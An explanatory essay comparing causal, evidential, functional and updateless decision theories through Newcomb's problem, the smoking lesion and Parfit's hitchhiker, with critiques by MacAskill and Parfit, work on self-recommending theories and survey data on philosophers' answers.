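# How to judge a decision theory: expert agreement, absurd verdicts and the behaviour it produces

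## Decision theories and the problems that divide them

A decision theory is a rule for determining which option is rational, given an agent's beliefs and desires. For most choices, the rule is simply to take the option with the best prospects. But a small family of puzzles, the oldest published in 1969, shows that "the best prospects" can mean several different things, and that people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about what to do.

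Academic philosophers have mostly argued over causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under EDT, she should choose the act that would be the best news. Since about 2009, writers around the discussion site LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the theory of AI, have added timeless (TDT), updateless (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Supporters of these theories disagree about the puzzles and also about what would settle them. The puzzles come first here because the second disagreement is hard to understand without them.

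### Expected utility

All of these theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying affects his chance of passing. Suppose he values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 90%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

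So the formula needs the probability of each outcome *if* the agent does the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of o. The theories differ over what "if" means. The difference hardly matters for the student, since studying both causes passing and is a sign of it. It matters more when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

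EDT reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together, divided by the probability of a, and it measures how strongly the agent would expect o on learning that she had done a:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

When an EDT agent imagines choosing differently, she holds fixed every correlation between her act and the world, so she also imagines a change in whatever her act is evidence for.

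Causal theorists think that this steers by the wrong thing. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but the first toss does nothing to the second. A good decision, on their view, aims at good outcomes and not at evidence of them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write CDT in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

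CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" operator sets the act to a as if by outside intervention and recalculates only what is causally downstream of it, so a CDT agent holds fixed everything that her act does not cause. If CDT and EDT agents observe something relevant before choosing, they both condition on it before evaluating their acts.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle in which the two formulas give different answers. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted she would one-box. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

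| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility, and let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers as for two-boxers. An EDT agent computes:

One-boxing: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is good enough. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) uses an accuracy of 90%, which gives an expected $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. At 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.

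In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis gave a more general form of the threshold. He averaged the predictor's reliability with people who take the thousand and its reliability with people who decline it. EDT favours one-boxing when that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If each extra dollar matters less to the agent as they get richer, r is a little higher than 0.001, and so the threshold is a little higher too.

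A CDT agent instead starts with her probability, q, that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot affect q, so one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, and the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. The table leads to the same conclusion by what decision theorists call dominance, because the bottom row pays $1,000 more than the top row in each column.

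Schmidtz and Wright show how much depends on how one draws the table. If the columns are labelled "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates. Dominance reasoning misled the student because his choice of row changed the probability of each column, and the evidential theorist says that the first table misleads in the same way. The causal theorist replies that studying influences the result of an exam, whereas taking one box does not influence a forecast already made. Both sides have the arithmetic and the facts right, and they disagree only about whether a correlation without influence should count.

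Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box, according to Benford (2010), who worked with him. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who brought the puzzle into print, preferred to take both boxes. He wrote that "to almost everyone, it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done," but that people split almost evenly between the two choices.

### The smoking lesion and the copy

EDT looks awkward in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of everyone else gets the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, since she either has the lesion or does not, and smoking adds $1,000 in both cases. EDT recommends refraining, because smoking would be evidence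 that she has the lesion and is therefore likely to get cancer.

Smoking really does cause cancer, and readers may find this hard to forget. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) uses chewing gum and throat abscesses instead. In its example, gum-chewers die of abscesses far more often than other people, but a gene explains the gap. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, against 99% of those who abstain. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, and it looks deadly only because carriers tend to chew it. An agent who avoids gum because chewers die more often therefore raises her own risk.

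Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably works by way of a craving, and an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing further about the lesion from her decision to smoke. The correlation then disappears, and EDT permits her to smoke. But proponents of the defence generally accept that the same reasoning makes EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem, so EDT loses the verdict that attracted many people to it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT but think the lesion case is unfair to it, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation that is supposed to deter them would not exist. They advise philosophers to replace the example with less contrived ones that raise the same issue.

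The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy is easier to take seriously. Two players who reason exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, which pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. EDT recommends cooperating, because an agent who cooperates can be confident that her copy has too.

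Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor. In both, the agent can take a thousand or leave it, and she gets a million only if some process she cannot affect has the result one would expect for someone who leaves the thousand. That process need not be a forecast or happen before she chooses. It can be a replica of the agent making the same choice. Because the reliability required is so low, even a poor replica will do, such as another person who thinks somewhat as she does. Lewis was responding to readers who wanted to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, since prisoner's dilemmas, he wrote, are "deplorably common in real life". He thought one should defect however alike the two players are.

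### Choosing the output of a computation

CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking, while EDT recommends one-boxing and not smoking. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, argued that a consistent agent must follow the same theory's recommendation in both problems, because in each one something she cannot influence determines whether she gets the big prize, and she then decides whether to accept a sure thousand.

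Yudkowsky wanted to one-box and also smoke (or chew), and he argued that the two problems differ even by CDT's own standards. A CDT agent who could bind herself in advance would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would have no reason to commit to not smoking, because that would have no effect on the lesion.

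His explanation is that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. Under TDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of the computation she runs, everywhere that computation occurs. When she considers another choice, she imagines a different output in all of those places, including the predictor's model of her, and holds fixed whatever does not depend on that output.

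FDT is the 2017 successor to TDT. It asks which output of one's own decision function would have the best results:

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a map of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. FDT uses the same operator as CDT, but where a CDT agent varies her physical act, an FDT agent varies the output of her decision function on these inputs. This also varies everything that has what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence on that output. Two processes have this relation when they compute the same function, so that both would differ if its output did. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, because if one had been green, the other would still have been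 pink.

An FDT agent holds fixed everything that does not subjunctively depend on her decision function's output. She one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on that output, and she smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not. She also cooperates with her copy in the prisoner's dilemma. These verdicts take the map G of subjunctive dependencies as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for constructing it.

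UDT changes a different part of the machinery, the treatment of evidence. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an agent that does not revise its probabilities in the usual way when it observes something. It follows the policy that looked best before any observation was in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a later version, in which f is a complete policy (a list of what to do on each possible input) and E is a possible history of the world:

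UDT: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements policy f. The agent compares whole policies, keeping her initial probabilities fixed. She finds the best f once, and from then on looks up what it prescribes.

Dai's example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, so paying can only lose her money on this toss. But before the toss, with a reliable predictor, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays.

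### Two cases where the agent can see the result

FDT also disagrees with EDT when the agent already knows how things have turned out. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she can see into both boxes and sees that both are full. The predictor put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can't change what is in them. EDT now agrees, because the agent has seen the million and conditions on its being there. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,001,000.

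FDT recommends taking only the box with the million. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. If her decision function outputs "one box" when she sees two full boxes, she has a 0.99 chance of $1,000,000 and a 0.01 chance of finding the second box empty and taking the $1,000, for an expected $990,010. If it outputs "two boxes", she has a 0.01 chance of $1,001,000 and a 0.99 chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million, because if her function output "two boxes", the second box would probably have been empty when she looked.

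The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure but feels very different. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, should she pay? CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, since the rescue has already happened. An agent who foresees that she will reason this way cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her behind. FDT recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the rescue corresponds to the million and the cash withdrawal to the thousand.

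These are the verdicts that they assign to the three theories, with EDT taken in its plain form, without the tickle defence:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
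| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Do not pay | Do not pay | Pay |

### How the theories came about

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, he presented it as a conflict between two principles that most theorists accepted, dominance and the maximising of expected utility. The standard form of expected utility then used conditional probabilities. Richard Jeffrey had set it out in 1965, and it is now called EDT. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested resolving the conflict by replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". Since the act does not affect the forecast, that probability is the same for either choice, and maximising expected utility then recommends the same act as dominance.

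Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the suggestion and separated the two theories, calling EDT's quantity "value" and CDT's "utility". Other versions of CDT followed. Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, did without Stalnaker's conditionals. He listed the agent's hypotheses K about how outcomes depend causally on her act, and scored each act a by Σ P(K) × U(K and a). He thought that the various causal theories had more in common than they appeared to, and they all two-box in Newcomb's problem.

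The newer theories developed mostly on the internet. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and Dai's post followed that August. Dai wrote it partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. Yudkowsky's long paper came out in 2010. In 2017, he and Nate Soares recast its central idea as FDT in a paper written to persuade philosophers.

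### What could count as a test

Most choices are unlike these problems. CDT, EDT and FDT will normally give the same advice to someone deciding whether to study or which road to take to work. Yudkowsky and Soares say the three theories must agree when the act causes everything correlated with it, apart from the agent's own decision function. Success in everyday choices therefore does little to favour one theory over another.

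The obvious ways of choosing between decision theories in the puzzles tend to assume which theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that even dominance, which looks neutral, has a different version in every theory. Two-boxing dominates if we hold fixed what CDT holds fixed, but not if we hold fixed the link between forecast and choice.

An experiment will not settle the matter either. Yudkowsky notes that each theory can fit what happens after the act the agent performs, and that they disagree about the consequences of acts she did not perform. He imagines each side proposing a test that would come out as it expects. The timeless theorist tells the causal theorist to try taking a single box, just once, and see what is in it. The causal theorist would rather have some outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the one-box button for a committed two-boxer, who would then get nothing.

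One-boxers point to the money they win and taunt two-boxers with the question Lewis used as a title, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. If the theories agree on nearly every ordinary choice, and each has its own explanation of what went right or wrong in the rest, it is unclear what standard could show that one of them is better.

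## Whether acts, agents or decision rules are being judged

When one-boxers taunt two-boxers about money, they are comparing people, and those who take one box do tend to end up richer. Two-boxers point to the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, which is a comparison of the acts open to one person on one occasion. Both comparisons can be accurate, so the dispute may partly be about which one a decision theory is supposed to make. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, looks at how rich a theory's followers become, not at what each act adds.

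*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the moral philosopher William MacAskill (2019), keeps such comparisons apart with a term from ethics, "evaluative focal point", which means whatever a theory evaluates. Theories usually evaluate acts, but they can also evaluate characters, motives, dispositions, beliefs or sets of rules. They can also judge one of these through another. Rule-consequentialists, for instance, judge sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. On this view, the right act sometimes has worse consequences than another act the person could have done.

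MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The criterion is the standard that makes a choice rational, whether or not anyone uses it to decide, and the procedure is the method an agent actually uses to choose. In chess, the criterion is checkmate, but a player who consulted only that standard would have no idea how to open. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on and valuing rooks above bishops. Similarly, someone could act rightly by the utilitarian's criterion all her life without having heard of utilitarianism, and someone who tries to apply the theory might do worse by its criterion because people feel that she is using them.

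The answer to Newcomb's problem depends on what is being evaluated. A causal theorist says that once the boxes are on the table, the best act is to take both. She can consistently say that when the predictor makes its forecast, it is best to be a one-boxer, because her disposition will then affect what goes into the box. An evidential theorist is in the same position when the boxes are transparent. Once she sees that both are full, EDT recommends taking both, but before looking she would rather be someone who leaves the thousand.

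### Whether FDT and CDT are rivals

MacAskill found that Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate several different things in their 2017 FDT paper. Sometimes they compare the earnings of agents who follow FDT with those of agents who follow CDT. Sometimes they ask what an agent would earn on average if she faced the same problem repeatedly. In one place they defend an agent who accepts a poor result in the world she observes because she also considers worlds where she would have observed something else. MacAskill thinks they most often treat the best theory as the one that would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she followed it.

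That is a standard for decision procedures, whereas philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness, which assess acts directly. He therefore says that FDT is "not playing the same game" and that it is odd to compare the three as rivals.

MacAskill also doubts that FDT would win a contest between procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If a long-dead predictor has already filled the boxes, a parent who doesn't know what is in them should hope that she follows EDT or FDT, but a parent who has looked inside should hope that she follows CDT and takes both. If people burn followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory is better. He adds that no human brain could carry out the calculations any of these theories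 requires, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of simple heuristics that resembles none of them.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that "what makes a decision good inside a brain?" and "what makes a decision good inside an AI?" are two ways of asking the same question. He is responding to people who explain the dispute by saying that philosophers ask what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers ask what algorithm to build. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, and he sees no reason for the rules of choice to depend on what the chooser is made of. He also says that FDT is mainly meant as a criterion of rightness. It is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it concerns which outputs an agent produces, whatever steps she takes to reach them.

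The point about brains and machines doesn't really answer MacAskill, because his distinction between a criterion and a procedure applies even to a single person. Someone who believes CDT is the correct criterion can, without contradiction, refuse to follow it as a procedure or to build a machine that does, because some other procedure may have better effects.

Bensinger's claim that FDT is a criterion is a better reply. One could say that an act is rational only if the best procedure would select it, where the best procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it all her life. This criterion assesses acts, as CDT does, and it contradicts CDT about Newcomb's problem. MacAskill seems right that the FDT paper was unclear about what it was assessing, but even after this is cleared up, the two sides still disagree about whether an act can be rational because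 of the procedure it comes from.

Abram Demski, who works on these theories, suggested a more precise standard in his reply to MacAskill. He said UDT "gets the most utility" in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value according to the probabilities the agent starts with. MacAskill had seen this idea in a comment on his draft, and he objected with an example. An agent at first expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus, even though her starting probabilities favour avocado.

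Demski answers that a policy specifies what the agent will do given what she has learned. Even by her starting probabilities, "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better than "choose avocado whatever happens". So an agent following UDT still uses evidence about which sandwich she likes. UDT departs from ordinary updating in cases like the transparent boxes, where what the agent would do on seeing something affects whether she sees it.

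### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill would rather keep CDT and apply it to everything. According to this view, global CDT, the right act, disposition or rule is the one with the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is then the right act, assuming that the other player would use the money poorly. But it may still be best to be a person who cooperates. This could be because she will face many such dilemmas, because others can tell what she is like, or because they offer her the chance to cooperate only if she has cooperated before. Likewise, it is best to be a hitchhiker who pays, although paying is the wrong act once she is in the city.

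This explains why a rational person would try to become trustworthy, which is much of what supporters of FDT want. But it doesn't support their claim that the hitchhiker acts rationally when she hands over the $1,000. MacAskill says the act is irrational but comes from a rational disposition.

Global CDT can also give verdicts that an agent cannot satisfy together. The hitchhiker cannot both have the best disposition and do the right thing in the city, because if she is certain to do the right thing there, she has the wrong disposition and the driver leaves her in the desert.

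### The armed robber

Philosophers were discussing theories that recommend their own violation long before FDT. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. He called a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. This can happen through incompetence, as with a thief who keeps getting caught, but Parfit thought such cases showed nothing about the theory. He was interested in people, such as the hitchhiker who cannot lie convincingly, who never do what is worse for them but would be better off with a different disposition.

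Parfit took another example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the whole family may well be killed so that nobody can describe the robber's car. If the man refuses, the robber may well kill a child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children, because he loves them. Threats are useless against someone in this state, so the robber can only leave.

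Parfit says it was rational for the man to take the drug, even though he then acts very irrationally. He thinks any plausible theory of rationality must agree. The self-interest theory recommends becoming someone who violates it, so why doesn't this refute the theory?

Parfit answers that the theory gives each person one substantive aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. Being rational is at most a means to a good life or a part of one, and where it makes a person's life worse, the theory recommends that he stop being rational if he can. The hitchhiker's night in the desert is therefore not the result of following the theory. If he could have made himself trustworthy and did not, he went against its recommendation. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and who is not to blame if the patient refuses and dies.

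The philosopher David Gauthier thought instead that if a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that the drugged man might also burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beat his children because he loves them. Gauthier had said that the man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore changed the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows its effects. The burning and beating now achieve nothing, but they still come from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier must call them rational.

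In another of Parfit's cases, two people live on a desert island, and one uses a bomb to threaten and enslave the other. The victim makes himself into someone who ignores threats, and his neighbour can see this. Then, in a momentary lapse, the neighbour threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later said that a person need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make his life worse. Parfit answered that the disposition might have done the man more good than harm, by saving his life in the past, but that he should still hand over the coconut.

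FDT would not recommend burning the manuscripts, since nothing the man wants depends on his decision function producing that output. The coconut case is more of a problem for FDT. Whether someone makes a threat can depend on how he expects his victim to respond, and when it does, FDT may recommend refusing because a policy of refusing prevents threats.

### Whether a theory should recommend itself

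Parfit thinks a theory can be correct even if it recommends that people stop following it. Others count such a recommendation against a theory. The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory to use on a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can ask which theory each theory recommends choosing. A theory is self-recommending if it ranks itself among the best choices.

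Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) defines a self-recommending decision theory in terms of comprehensive strategies, which pick an act for every decision problem an agent could face. A theory is self-recommending, for an agent with certain beliefs and values, when the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it ranks highest.

Meacham excludes some agents for whom failing the test would mean little. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better if she were someone who always bets on heads, but the fault is in her memory. Meacham also excludes agents who expect their values to change and agents who expect that they won't always follow the theory.

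Both EDT and CDT can still fail. EDT fails with the transparent boxes, because an EDT agent who has not yet looked expects to end up poorer than people who always take one box. CDT fails in a puzzle called Satan's Apple, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

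Eve's choice about one piece makes no difference to whether the total is infinite, so she is always better off accepting the piece in front of her. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had followed a rule of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping, she would have stayed in Eden with nearly the whole apple. CDT therefore ranks following that rule above following CDT.

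CDT can also recommend its own replacement in Newcomb's problem, depending on when the predictor does its work. Suppose that at noon a CDT agent learns about a predictor with 99% accuracy, which will examine her at one o'clock, and suppose that she can change her own dispositions. If she becomes a one-boxer before the examination, this causes a 0.99 chance that the opaque box will contain the million. If she makes the change afterwards, it has no effect on the box. Let q be her probability, after the examination, that the box is full. CDT then gives these expected payoffs:

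| When she decides | Become a one-boxer | Remain a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the examination | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| After the examination | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

At noon she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change. By two o'clock, the change would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

If another predictor examined her at eleven that morning, she has no causal reason to become a one-boxer in its game. So at noon she turns herself into an agent who one-boxes against predictors that examine her after noon and two-boxes against those that examined her earlier. She will also cooperate with copies made from her after noon and defect against copies made before, so she is not an FDT agent. Writers on LessWrong call her new rule "son of CDT".

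Bensinger thinks the cut-off at noon is arbitrary and appears only because the agent started from a flawed theory. A causal theorist can reply that noon is when the agent became able to influence her future dispositions, and that influence is what has always mattered in CDT.

Meacham describes a predictor that made its forecast before the agent was born. No change she makes to herself can influence that forecast, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000. CDT still passes the test of self-recommendation, because judged by its causal effects, a strategy of one-boxing against this predictor loses $1,000, just as the act does. CDT fails the test only when the agent could still gain by changing herself.

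Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend the standard theories by attributing Eve's trouble to her inability to bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to taking only a hundred pieces, CDT would let her do so. Meacham thinks this changes the problem, because an Eve who can bind herself has an extra option. Omniscience would help too, he says, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who lack it. Other theories avoid the disaster without giving Eve any new powers.

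His own example is cohesive decision theory, which recommends the act from the strategy that had the highest expected utility according to the agent's initial beliefs and values. The agent does what she would have bound herself to do, although she never bound herself. This is very close to UDT. The theory has a causal and an evidential version. The causal version should still recommend taking both boxes when the prediction was made before the agent's birth, since a CDT agent would have had no reason to bind herself to do anything else.

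Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, goes further than Meacham and argues that a theory that does not recommend itself cannot be correct. Suppose a theory is correct, meaning that it permits exactly the rationally permissible options, but forbids agents to use it. Then it would be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are always right. Pettigrew thinks this is impossible for an ideal agent who can work out what the theory recommends, so the theory cannot be correct.

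He does not think passing the test shows much, because a theory that permits everything recommends itself. So does maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case for any rule is a problem in which only the lowest possible utility is available, so by maximin's own standard no rule is better than maximin.

Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory passes the test too, while a version that gives extra weight to risk fails. Pettigrew also reported that nearly all rules for agents with imprecise probabilities fail. However, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) concluded in *Choosing How to Choose* that popular rules of this kind never straightforwardly undermine themselves.

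These results do not help to choose between CDT, EDT and FDT. Savage's version assumes that the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice, and Newcomb's problem is difficult because the two are correlated. In Pettigrew's calculations, the value of using a theory is just the value of the options it picks. But Newcomb's predictor and Schelling's robber respond to the kind of agent they face. The man with the drug has a reason to stop being rational even if all his rational judgements would have been correct. In cases like these, Parfit's position seems stronger than Pettigrew's.

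Even if CDT's failure to recommend itself counted against it, that would not support whatever it recommends instead. Gauthier argued that the self-interest theory recommends believing his theory, and that his theory must therefore be true. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing. The same objection applies to the argument that FDT is correct because CDT agents would choose to become more like FDT agents.

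### FDT as a theory of commitment

A LessWrong post of July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that supporters of FDT were never really doing decision theory. It introduces commitment theory with the example of a blackmailer who can predict his victim almost perfectly. He demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, but making the threat costs him a little, and he makes it only if he predicts that she will pay. Everyone agrees that she should commit in advance to not paying, if she can.

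The post generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. In practice she behaves like an FDT agent, but she doesn't have to believe that these acts are rational. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how people should make their future selves choose irrationally.

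If this is right, MacAskill's complaint that FDT and CDT are not rivals is a reason to keep both. A causal theorist can take FDT's advice about what to become without accepting that her choices have any bearing on the past. Supporters of FDT can also explain its most alarming recommendations, such as accepting death in MacAskill's Bomb case, as loyalty to one's past self.

Global CDT offers a similar reconciliation, but the post's author thinks it fails in a version of counterfactual mugging where the predictor replaces the coin with a fact that was settled all along, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. Once the agent learns the answer, she knows that the alternative in which she wins $10,000 was never possible, and global CDT gives it no weight even when evaluating dispositions. She will refuse to pay unless she happened to acquire a suitable disposition before she learned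 the answer. The great commitment, by contrast, is supposed to cover cases she never thought of.

The post calls the great commitment tautologically good, but for a CDT agent this is true only of predictions not yet made. Extending the commitment to a predictor that examined her yesterday would cost her $1,000 and cause nothing good. The author replies that hardly anyone faces this problem, because nobody has been predicting people closely enough for it to matter. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't resolve the problem in a thought experiment where such a predictor exists.

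It is also unclear what the great commitment covers. To know what it would have been good to commit to, the agent has to know what would have happened if she had committed to something else, which the post leaves for causal and evidential theorists to argue about. She also has to know how far back "beforehand" goes. Meacham faced the same difficulty in defining an agent's initial beliefs. Using the first beliefs she ever held seemed arbitrary to him, and he was more attracted to using the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. The proposal also assumes that people can bind themselves merely by deciding to.

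Many supporters of FDT will feel that the post concedes too much, because they think the hitchhiker is right to pay, not just right to become someone who would. The author sympathises with them, and says the commitment framing fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions about choice that it tries to set aside.

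## Whether agreement among experts shows that a theory is right

Most specialists in decision theory say they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends. Perhaps people who are unsure about the problem should defer to them, just as a patient usually does well to accept the treatment that most medical specialists favour, even if she can't follow the research behind it.

### Surveys of philosophers

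In 2009, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers Survey. It had 30 questions, including whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, and 931 faculty members from 99 departments took part. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (Shulman, 2013) compared their answers with those of undergraduates, specialists in decision theory and readers of LessWrong. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to a larger survey in 2020, and 1,785 finished it. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks down the new answers by field.

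| Group | People | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 70% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 10% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |

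The last column is the best one for comparing the two surveys, because the 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, while the 2020 percentages leave them out. More than half of the undergraduates said they were not familiar enough with Newcomb's problem to answer, and about two-fifths of the philosophers who finished the 2020 survey gave no view on it.

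Philosophers as a whole are divided, with a modest majority for two-boxing among those who choose. Specialists lean much further towards two-boxing, but there are few of them. In 2009, 19 took two boxes and 8 took one. In 2020, about 35 took two and 10 took one. In groups this small, the increase from 70% to 78% could easily be due to chance.

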